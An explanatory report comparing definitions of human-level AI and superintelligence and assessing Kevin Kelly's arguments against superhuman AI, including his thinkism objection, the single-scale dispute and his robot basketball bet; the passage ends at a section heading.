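# Is superhuman intelligence a near-term prospect, and how does it differ from human-level general AI?

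## What do "human-level" and "superhuman" AI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that does virtually all of that work far better than the best people. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it is neither AGI nor ASI because it can do nothing else.

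In practice people blur these terms, using "AGI" for both early language models and superhuman AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked researchers what the word now means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that many people who use it today mean ASI, or something like consciousness. He himself thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could discuss almost any subject.

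Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point" and that he and other pioneers always expected machines to go past it. He may be right, but someone can believe that AGI is close and still think superintelligence is remote or impossible. The writer Kevin Kelly, for example, doubts that "smarter than humans" means anything definite. To argue about these claims, we need to know what each side would count as AGI or superintelligence.

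### The main definitions

Superhuman AI was defined before human-level AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition doesn't include a human-level stage. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned that the machine could design better machines than people can, and concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make. His inference could start from much less than his definition requires, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough.

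Three decades later the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that is brilliant only at mathematics and code would not qualify. He left open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious.

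OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI in terms of jobs, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than "human-level" suggests, because a system that only equals people doesn't meet it.

The most widely used scale, "Levels of AGI", comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023). In *Position*, they reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and found that some left out performance. Their scale rates a system on how well it does a task and how wide a range of tasks it does that well.

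| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | the voice assistant Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the image generator Dall-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue |
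| 5. Superhuman | better than all humans | the chess program Stockfish |

A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical work doesn't count, and a system that could do the work qualifies whether or not anyone uses it. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1, although they rated them Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays. They call a general system at Level 5 an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

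"Levels of AGI" places most older definitions of AGI closest to Level 2 and the definition in OpenAI's charter at Level 4. Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" can therefore mean systems two levels apart.

Shane Legg, one of the people who popularised the term AGI, worked on that paper and on a longer one from DeepMind three years later. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, put three points on a single line:

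- AGI performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.
- ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.
- Universal AI is the theoretical limit, an ideal agent with the highest possible average score across every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. No computer can actually run it. Real systems can only approximate it from below.

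The third point is mostly of theoretical interest, since it shows that "more intelligent than ASI" has a definite meaning and that the line has an end. Genewein and colleagues are unusually concrete about the second. They ask the reader to picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI reliably beats that group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less, which means matching hundreds of thousands of years of expert labour in about a year. Most people who say "superhuman AI" in conversation have something far less capable in mind.

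### Comparator, breadth and margin

These definitions differ mostly in whom the machine has to match or beat (the comparator), on what share of tasks it has to do so (the breadth), and by how much (the margin), rather than in their theories of intelligence.

| Definition | Comparator | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | the cleverest person | all intellectual activities | far ahead |
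| Bostrom, superintelligence | the best human brains | practically every field | far ahead |
| OpenAI, AGI | "humans", unspecified | most economically valuable work | any lead |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | the median skilled adult | most cognitive tasks | a tie is enough |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | every human | most cognitive tasks | any lead |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | the median human | most cognitive tasks | a rough match |
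| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | large groups of experts | virtually all tasks | a clear step above |

Whether an AI counts as human-level depends on which people it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues treat their AGI as equivalent to Competent AGI, but Morris and colleagues measure percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill. This restriction makes little difference for writing English but an enormous difference for reading X-rays. A system at the 40th percentile of radiologists falls short of Competent, even though it reads X-rays better than nearly everyone on Earth.

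Other definitions compare AI with different people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building either AGI or superintelligence, defines "weak" AGI as matching the average human and "full" AGI as working at or beyond expert level on roughly all intellectual tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists more points of comparison, from the typical worker to the best professional in each field. It concludes that differences of definition explain part of the disagreement about when AGI will come, but that much of the disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition.

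In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) rejects the human comparator, arguing that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and no standard list of tasks exists on which to average them. The mathematical argument seems right, but it is a weaker objection to using the term, because a definition can specify which people it means and which tools they have. Genewein and colleagues have to specify this because humans get more capable as their technology improves. In the extreme case, humans could "match" an ASI on any problem by first building an ASI and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues therefore use experts limited to 2010 technology as their comparison.

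Definitions also differ on how many tasks a system must do well. Morris and colleagues require only *most* tasks at every level, so a system could beat every human at 60% of cognitive tasks, do badly at the rest, and still count as ASI. Bostrom would not call that system a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a modest human standard but are strict about breadth. Their test covers ten cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 57%, and long-term memory was among its weakest areas.

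As for the margin, most authors leave it at an adverb. One attempt to do better is *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which borrows its name from a scale for ranking civilisations by their energy use. It sorts tasks into families and, for each family, calculates

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{\sigma_\Delta}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $q_A$ is the AI's average score, $q_H$ is the average score of a group of human experts, $s$ is the standard deviation across tasks of the gap between their scores, and $n$ is the number of tasks. The AI counts as superhuman in a family if $m$ reaches a threshold, for instance 2. Its coverage is the share of families in which it is superhuman.

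This formula doesn't measure the size of the AI's lead, which is what Good and Bostrom meant by "far" and "much". A large $m$ only shows that the lead is probably real. Suppose the AI leads the experts by one point on average, and the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 25 tasks, $\sigma_\Delta$ is 2 and $m$ is 0.5, so the AI fails. With 900 tasks of the same kind, $\sigma_\Delta$ is a third and $m$ is 3, so the same AI passes.

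### One system, several verdicts

Take an invented system and give it six tasks. The scores are percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill.

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Proving theorems | above every human |
| Finding security flaws in software | above every human |
| Drafting contracts | 80th percentile |
| Diagnosing illness from written notes | 65th percentile |
| Learning an unfamiliar skill | 55th percentile |
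| Running a project for several months | 15th percentile |

If these six tasks stand for all cognitive work, the system is a Competent AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues, because it reaches the median on five of them. It isn't an AGI under OpenAI's charter, at least as Morris and colleagues read it, because that would require the 99th percentile on most tasks, meaning at least four, and the system reaches it on only two. It is superhuman in mathematics and software security compared with the best human brains, which is Bostrom's standard, but it is far from being a superintelligence.

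The charter refers to *economically valuable* work, so the six tasks could instead be weighted by the wages people earn from them. If running projects accounts for 60% of those wages, the system is below the median on most of the work by value and fails to meet even the Competent bar. The example illustrates a result that Majumdar proves formally: a claim that a system is "general" holds only relative to a stated mix of tasks, and a small change in the mix can overturn it.

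The result also changes if the system is compared with all adults instead of skilled ones. Hardly any adult can draft a sound contract or diagnose a patient from notes, so the system now ranks near the top on four tasks, and its project management might even look average. The same system now seems close to superhuman, and a journalist could accurately describe it either way.

The invented scores are deliberately uneven. AI researchers often call a system's profile "jagged" when it is far above people at some abilities and below them at others. If the profile were perfectly even, most of these disputes would disappear, because the verdict would barely depend on which tasks were on the list.

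### Faster, more numerous, or better

So far the lead has been in test scores, but there are other ways to be ahead. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter.

A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At a hundred times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in less than four days.

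A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any current thinking system across many very general domains. It does best on work that can be split into parts.

A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals. No number of chimpanzees could produce a mathematical proof, however long they had.

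A human-level AI might easily achieve the first two forms. Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy a digital system exactly, memories included, and can run it faster on better hardware. Whoever builds one competent digital engineer can have ten thousand as soon as they can pay for the computers. Many copies of an AGI that never exceeded the human median on any test could therefore together outproduce any firm on Earth at some kinds of work. Whether to call the copies "superhuman" depends on whether they are compared with one engineer or a company of them.

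Adding speed or numbers helps only to a point. The reading group's guide uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The hypothetical system above would still be a poor project manager if it ran a thousand times faster.

One reader in the discussion below the guide objected that greater numbers don't produce greater quality, even among humans. The world has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that in science, earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Neither side had data that could settle the question. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so all three could do the same things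 in the long run.

### Are organisations already superintelligent?

Superintelligence may already exist if the term covers groups of ordinary minds. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argued this in a talk at Harvard in November 2025. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have abilities that no person has alone. One of his examples was Kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory workers get carefully chosen information about the whole production process and use it to improve their own step. Together, the workers can build a car and keep improving how they build it, though none of them could build one alone.

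Weyl had a practical aim, because he thinks engineers who picture AI as a separate mind, rather than as an extension of human cooperation, build systems that are dangerous and less useful. His observation about organisations is clearly true even if he is wrong about this.

Bostrom had rejected the conclusion in 1998. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, he wrote, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The reading group's guide makes a similar point about slowness. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the company can respond only through whichever employee is there, and all the organisation's cleverness went into procedures set months earlier.

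Weyl compares AI with a single individual and doesn't require much breadth. Bostrom uses the same comparison but requires superiority in nearly every field, a standard organisations don't meet. They don't really disagree about any fact, but Weyl's point shows the problem with using "superhuman" loosely. If beating any single person at designing an aircraft were enough, Boeing would have qualified long ago, and a machine that did the same would be nothing new in kind. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring AI to outperform organisations, but that standard is so high that an AI could transform science and industry without meeting it. They concede that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably be a superintelligence of a sort, between their AGI and their ASI.

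### Fixing the terms

No definition is standard, so this report picks one for each term and flags exceptions. AGI, or human-level general AI, means a single system that does nearly all the cognitive tasks people do, about as well as a typical capable adult. "Superhuman" describes performance in a named domain and means better than the best people in it. Superintelligence, or ASI, means a system that greatly exceeds the best people in virtually all cognitive domains. Surveys of forecasters use other wordings, and their dates make sense only alongside those wordings.

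"Near term" here means within about five years, by the end of 2031. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in everyday products, and when it has measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. This report counts a capability as having arrived when it first exists, so a superintelligence that existed in one laboratory in December 2031 would count as near-term even if it didn't reach its first customer until 2035.

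## Why does Kevin Kelly expect AI but not superhuman AI?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, has long expected great things of AI. In *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly (2010) wrote that hardly anything could change the world as much as cheap, powerful AI that was available everywhere. He described an AI that "learns and improves itself" and thought it would disrupt our lives hundreds of times more than electricity had.

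Kelly doesn't think this AI will be superhuman. He gave his reasons in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay for the magazine Backchannel. Nine prominent AI experts on a conference panel had recently agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away, but Kelly thought there was no evidence for this. He compared people who wait for a superhuman AI to members of the cargo cults of Micronesia, who prayed after the Second World War for aircraft to return with more goods.

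### The five counter-claims

Kelly lists five assumptions that he thinks people make when they expect superhuman AI soon, and sets five claims of his own against them.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim | What follows if Kelly is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No AI could count as smarter than people overall |
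| We will make AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AI won't be either | No single system could do everything well, so there would be no AGI either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can emulate human thought | AI would think unlike people, but might still outperform them |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | Improvement would stop somewhere, perhaps far above people |
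| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | A superhuman AI would change the world more slowly |

If intelligence has no overall scale, or if every gain at one kind of thinking means a loss at another, then no single AI can beat people at everything. Kelly's claims about silicon, limits and progress are much weaker objections to superhuman AI, because all three could be true even if a superintelligence existed.

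Part of the mismatch arises because Kelly is arguing against a whole story, in which an AI soon improves itself without limit, takes over, and either saves or enslaves everyone. People who expect superintelligence don't have to believe all of that story. Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which requires neither infinite intelligence nor human-like thought.

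Kelly answers the assumption about exponential growth separately, by arguing that only the resources going into AI grow exponentially.

### What Kelly accepts

Kelly says that AI is already here and will keep spreading. He expects engineers to invent ways of thinking that don't exist in biology, much as they invented propellers and fixed wings instead of copying birds' flapping. He expects some of the resulting systems to solve problems that people can't. He says AI will "for sure" exceed us in many dimensions and will have remade everything in our lives by the end of the century. He also agrees with people who worry about superhuman AI that engineers should make AI friendly and give it values that match ours.

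Kelly claims only that superhuman AI is highly unlikely. He writes that the chance is "greater than zero" because we know so little about intelligence. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth guarding against but shouldn't govern how we plan cities. He gives no probability or date, so nobody can score his forecast. "Highly unlikely" could mean a 1% chance or a 10% chance, which would justify very different precautions.

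Kelly rejects the idea of general-purpose AI as well as superintelligence. In his view, human thought is one peculiar kind of thought that evolved to keep one species alive, and an AI that did everything would do none of it very well. He compares AI to industrial machinery. After 200 years of development, machines as a class outdo any person at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person can do. If AI develops the same way, we will get neither AGI nor ASI.

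He has since repeated this view, calling the idea that AI is becoming general "an illusion" in the nexxworks interview *We need strategic optimism for building a better future*. But he also said there that people are building "a superintelligence at a planetary scale" by linking the world's computers, and that it will operate at a scale far beyond human intelligence. He expects it to have corresponding weaknesses, such as being slower or less adaptable than a small AI. This sounds very similar to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Kelly seems to object more to the idea of general AI than to the idea of superintelligence.

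### Does an AI have to think like a human to match one?

Many people expect human-level AI because of universal computation, the principle that any general-purpose computer can run any computation that another can. If thinking is a kind of computation, a silicon computer can do it. Kelly replies that the principle holds only for computers with unlimited memory and time. Real computers have neither, and a computation that takes a brain one second might take a different kind of machine a century. He concludes that two systems can think in equivalent ways in real time only if they run on equivalent materials, so very human-like thought will need something like living brain tissue. He adds that growing this tissue would be expensive, and that the closer it came to a real brain, the less reason there would be to grow it, since people can already produce a human in nine months.

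Kelly is right about time and memory, but his conclusion is about *how* a machine thinks, whereas claims about AGI and ASI concern what it can do. The chess program Stockfish beats every grandmaster, though it doesn't analyse positions the way they do. Kelly's own example of flight weakens his argument. An airliner doesn't fly like a bird, but it goes faster and carries more, and nobody had to build an affordable artificial bird before people could cross the Atlantic by air. Limits on time can also favour silicon, since a calculator does arithmetic much faster than a person.

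This would be an argument against human-level AI only if Kelly added that some tasks can be done only by human-like thinking, at least at a price anyone would pay. That could be true. Judging whether a joke will hurt someone's feelings might depend on having a similar brain and body, and Kelly does argue that people think with their whole bodies, including the nervous system in the gut. But some of his later remarks suggest otherwise. *AI as Alien Intelligence* (2025) quotes a 2023 podcast interview in which he said that the creativity of AI image generators was "legitimate" but alien, because they run on a different material from our brains. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, a February 2026 post on The Technium, he wrote that the AI in Waymo's driverless cars, which also runs on nothing like brain tissue, drives better than people do.

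The cost argument has also weakened. It was mainly about growing brain tissue, and Kelly now expects the cost of AI on silicon to fall sharply. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, another recent post on The Technium, he estimates that the cost of a given level of capability halves every six or seven months. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $1 in five and a half years. Brains still use very little energy, about 25 watts by his figure, which makes them cheaper to run but doesn't limit what a machine can do.

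### How far above people could the limit be?

Kelly thinks belief in superhuman AI depends on believing that intelligence can increase without limit. He argues that temperature, speed, space and time are finite, so reason probably is too. He asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't at our level or only slightly above it.

Some of Kelly's physics is doubtful, since cosmologists don't know whether space is finite. But even if he is right that intelligence is finite, its limit could be far above human level. Speed is finite too, and light travels at about 300 million metres per second, roughly 24 million times the sprinter Usain Bolt's top speed of a little over 12 metres per second. The scale used by Genewein and colleagues also has an end, the ideal agent that no computer can run, and they place ASI well short of it.

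How far AI can surpass people at a task depends on the distance between human performance and the best possible performance, which differs from task to task. In noughts and crosses the distance is zero, because a child who has learned the game can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. In chess the distance was large, but nobody could be sure of that until programs played far better than the world champion. Forecasting the exact weather two months ahead may be more like noughts and crosses, because tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast.

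Kelly's own examples show that people aren't at the maximum in every dimension of intelligence. Squirrels remember where they put several thousand acorns, and calculators beat every mathematician at arithmetic. We have no such direct comparison for general reasoning, but it would be strange if the human brain were at the limit. It evolved to run on about 25 watts, inside a skull that has to fit through a birth canal. Its fastest nerve signals travel at around 100 metres per second, while signals in electronics travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

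This doesn't prove that a computer can get far above people at science or strategy. Each step up might take so many more resources than the last that progress stops a little above human level, far below any theoretical limit. I. J. Good and Bostrom would find that harder to answer than the argument that intelligence is finite. Kelly no longer sounds sure where the limit is. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, a 2026 post on The Technium, he asks whether today's language models are 1% or 90% of the way to what is physically possible on a graphics chip, and says we would need a theory of intelligence to find out.

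### Thinkism

Kelly's best-known objection is about what a superhuman AI could achieve. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief, which he considers mistaken, that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In a 2008 post on The Technium, he told readers not to worry about the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to rapidly surpass ours, because "thinkism doesn't work".

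Kelly returned to the idea in 2017 with the example of ageing. He argues that no AI could work out how cells age just by reading every paper ever written and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run more experiments, which take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can narrow down the options, but they run faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, so researchers still have to spend time testing them against reality.

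Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a research project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. If a fraction $p$ of the time goes on thinking, and an AI does that part $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With $p = 0.4$, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster speeds up the project by a factor of only about 1.67, so it takes six years instead of ten. An AI that thinks a million times faster would save just a day or two more.

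In mathematics, $p$ is close to 1 because a proof needs no laboratory, and other mathematicians or a proof-checking program can verify it by reasoning alone. Kelly's objection is very weak there, which may be one reason mathematics is among the fields where AI has advanced most.

Even in laboratory science, the calculation treats the six years of experiments as fixed, but a cleverer researcher might not need all six. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, develops this point in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more progress you get if you add intelligence and keep everything else the same. He lists several factors that can limit these returns, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and institutions, and the laws of physics. He agrees with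 Kelly about particle physics, where he doubts that superintelligent researchers would do much better than today's without more data from accelerators.

Amodei differs from Kelly in arguing that intelligence gradually finds ways round these other factors, though they heavily constrain it at first. For example, researchers might invent an experiment that lets them learn from a dish of cells what they once had to learn from live animals. He also thinks that a small number of discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers would make them much more often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took about 25 more years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

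Suppose that better choices cut the time spent on experiments in the invented project from six years to one and a half. Because the thinking now takes almost no time, the project is finished more than six times as fast, even though the cells work at the same speed as before.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in such forecasts. Still, he rejects the overnight transformation that Kelly attacks, and Kelly has "no doubt" that a super AI could accelerate science. They disagree about how much, but Kelly gives no figure, so it is hard to tell how far apart they are.

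When an AI contributes to a discovery, it can be hard to measure what its intelligence added. Suppose a company announces that its AI helped work out what an enzyme does, and a university group replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the AI. The AI would have started with knowledge that took people years to gather, as Kelly would expect, but it might also have saved the group a long search, as Amodei would expect. To know how much credit the AI deserves, we would need to know how soon the group would have made the discovery without it.

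Most of the argument over thinkism is about what a superintelligence would achieve, not whether one will exist. *Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, argues that superintelligence would probably be "a fairly big deal" if it arrived. But Kelly also applies his criticism of thinkism to AI research. Inventing a better mind takes experiments, data, and trial and error, he says, so an AI couldn't simply think its way to a smarter successor. If so, AGI might not lead quickly to ASI. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, so unlike biologists, they don't have to wait for cells to grow. But the experiments still take time and can use enormous amounts of computing power, so AI research probably falls somewhere between mathematics and biology in how far thinking alone can advance it.

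### How his view has changed

Kelly's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (The Technium, 2025), written in November 2024 for *Wired*'s Middle East edition, repeats much of the 2017 essay. He insists on the plural "AIs", expects hundreds of specialised species, and says none will think like a human. He writes that AIs can go beyond humans in the way that whale intelligence does.

Kelly also thinks organisations would need five to ten years to absorb the AI they already have, even if it never improved again. A century ago, companies had to redesign their buildings and hierarchies to use electric motors and telephones. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about adoption, not about when a capability will first exist.

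His posts from 2026 depart further from the essay. In 2017 he stated as a fact that intelligence is not a single dimension, but in *Without a theory of intelligence* he asks whether it has one dimension or many and answers, "We don't know that either." He writes that nobody knows what intelligence is or how to measure it, and compares AI researchers to the engineers who spent decades building steam engines without a theory of heat. If intelligence might have a single dimension, "smarter than humans" might mean something, and Kelly can no longer rule out superhuman AI by definition.

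This is less of a reversal than it looks. He ended the 2017 essay by admitting that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence, and he still leans towards the view that intelligence has many dimensions. In a podcast interview, Every's *Transcript*, he said he suspected that intelligence is a compound, like salt, and that nobody has yet identified its elements. But a suspicion is a much weaker basis than a firm claim for calling superhuman AI a myth.

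Kelly comes closest to granting human-level AI in *Three Modes of Cognition*. He proposes three kinds of thinking that "together can make something like a human intelligence":

- *Knowledge reasoning* comes from reading and remembering nearly everything people have written. Kelly says that language models already greatly exceed humans at it, though he cites no measurements.
- *World sense* is a grasp of how physical objects behave. Driverless cars have some of it, but most AIs lack the common sense of a five-year-old.
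- *Continuous learning* is the ability to improve from experience on the job. Kelly says current AI doesn't have it. You can correct a chatbot's mistake, and it will have forgotten by the next conversation.

Kelly thinks a major reason AI agents haven't replaced human workers is that they don't learn continuously. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5.

In 2017 Kelly argued that no mind is general-purpose and that very human-like thought would need human-like tissue. In February 2026 he listed the main ingredients of human intelligence: knowledge and reasoning, world sense, and learning. He said that AI already had plenty of the first and a little of the second, and that the third was an active area of research. He doesn't say that anyone will combine all three in one system, and he points out that many jobs don't need all three. If someone did combine them, the system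 would have something like a human's range, with knowledge and reasoning far beyond any person's, and most people would call it superhuman. To deny that such a system could exist, Kelly would have to argue that adding world sense and learning must make it worse at reasoning.

Kelly still thinks it is wrong to picture a single all-powerful AI. The Technium's *Swarm Intelligence* describes a world 50 years from now in which "zillions" of small AIs surround us, ranging from barely smarter than an insect to mathematical genius. They depend on one another for guidance, checking and trust, and together they can do things that even the most powerful models of the time cannot do alone. Kelly expects the swarm to be fragile, seizing up if its parts are too closely connected and falling into chaos if they are too loosely connected. No company or government could control all of it, so he thinks people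 would have to tend it like a garden.

Whether a swarm of AIs would be a superintelligence depends on whether it counts as one system. Bostrom refused to count organisations, partly because they do many things worse than a single brain. A swarm of AIs might not have this weakness, since its members could share knowledge almost instantly and each might be brilliant. If the swarm outperformed the best people at nearly everything, Kelly and Bostrom would be disagreeing about whether to call it one AI or many. Machines would have overtaken us either way, but the answer would matter a great deal for who controls the swarm.

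### The basketball bet

Kelly has made at least one testable forecast. In 2026 he bet the writer Craig Mod a round of gelato that robots will not beat the best human basketball players by 2040. Under the terms given in The Technium's *Robot Basketball*, a full team of robots, none bigger than a professional player, would have to beat the best professionals in a regulation game, with the standard rules on substitutions and length. Kelly thinks robots will eventually do this, and that by 2040 they might beat a decent high-school team.

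Kelly's reasons are mostly about bodies. He estimates that a person generates perhaps 400 watts while playing basketball, whereas a robot needs about 500 watts just to walk and 2,000 to exert itself. Engineers have spent more than a century improving motors, so he doesn't expect this to change quickly. Robots also tend to break when they fall, and even minor damage can disable them. A machine that excels at just one of shooting, sprinting, jumping or dribbling is fairly easy to build, but one that excels at all four is much harder.

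Energy may be less of a problem than he thinks. A professional game has 48 minutes of play, and running at 2,000 watts for that long takes 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which about 10 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries can hold. Injury and combining skills look like harder problems.

Kelly could easily win this bet even if superintelligence already existed, since the usual definitions of AGI and ASI leave out physical work. But his belief in trade-offs does apply to AI. He expects that a robot good enough to beat professionals at basketball would be unable to win at volleyball, and he thinks minds also get better at one thing by getting worse at another.

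## Can anything be smarter than humans if intelligence is not one scale?

Kelly believes in trade-offs, and he also makes the broader claim that nobody can rank minds in a single order from stupid to clever. If he is right, asking when AI will become smarter than people may be like asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. This would be the most basic objection to superintelligence, because it would apply however good AI became.

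### The case against a single line

In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly complains that people treat intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a small animal at the quiet end, a genius near the loud end and superintelligence beyond that. He suggests trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Zoologists know of remarkable differences in how animals think, but he says they have no measurement that would rank these eight. He compares the single scale to the old ladder of evolution, which put fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Every living species has been evolving for equally long, so none is "more evolved" than another.

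The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They argue that there are a vast number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type matters. For any formula that combines them all into a single intelligence score, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives the same system a very different score. For example, recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a lot of processing, but it is unclear whether that should count towards intelligence alongside verbal puzzles, or how much.

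Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think such a mistake reveals only a blind spot, much as optical illusions do in people. If intelligence were a single scale, the same mistake might place the AI below a small child. Neither one silly error nor a high IQ score can therefore prove whether an AI has general intelligence. Even if IQ goes along with wider abilities in humans, it may not in a language model.

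### Winning on every dimension

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, something that beats us on all of them is smarter than we are. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates this with baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all of them, and is therefore a better centre fielder whichever skill matters most.

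This relationship is called dominance. The table compares the best people with two invented AIs, using scores out of 100.

| Ability | Best people | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 75 | 98 |
| Writing | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Long-term planning | 65 | 70 | 30 |
| Learning new skills | 70 | 72 | 40 |
| Understanding people | 75 | 78 | 55 |
| *Average, all abilities equal* | 68 | 75 | 62.6 |
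| *Average, 40% mathematics, 30% writing, 10% each for the rest* | 66 | 76 | 78.7 |

System B ranks below the best people if the five abilities count equally and far above them if mathematics and writing count for more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies directly to B, because whether it is "smarter" depends on how we weight the abilities, and no fact about B can settle that.

System A wins both times, and it would win with any other weights. If $w_i$ is the weight on ability $i$, and $a_i$ and $h_i$ are the scores of A and the best people, then A's overall lead is

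$$\sum_i w_i\,(a_i - h_i)$$

Every difference in brackets is positive and no weight is negative, so the total has to be positive. The same is true of more complicated formulas, as long as a higher score in any ability always raises the total. B's rank can differ between Model X and Model Y, but A ranks above the best people in both. Dominance doesn't require us to know how many points of writing are worth a point of mathematics, because A scores higher than the best people in both abilities.

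Likewise, if people keep the lead in just one ability, someone can declare people smarter by putting all the weight on it. But the usual definitions of superintelligence only require superiority in *virtually* all domains. Suppose an AI leads by 20 points in 98 abilities out of 100 and trails by 20 points in the other two. People come out ahead only if those two abilities carry more than half the total weight. Anyone who chose such weights would have to explain why two abilities matter more than the other 98 combined.

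A reader of the Princeton post objected that we know the component skills of playing centre field but not those of intelligence. This matters because the more abilities intelligence includes, the harder it is for an AI to beat the best people at all of them. If an AI has a 99% chance of beating the best people at each ability, and the chances are independent, it has about a 95% chance of winning at all of them if there are five, but less than a 1% chance if there are 500.

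We can avoid part of this problem by comparing performance on tasks. We can see who designs better drugs without a theory of intelligence, just as a baseball scout can see who catches more balls without a theory of muscles. The chances of doing well on different tasks also wouldn't be independent, since a system that is excellent at 499 tasks is probably good at the next one.

### A scale for every possible mind

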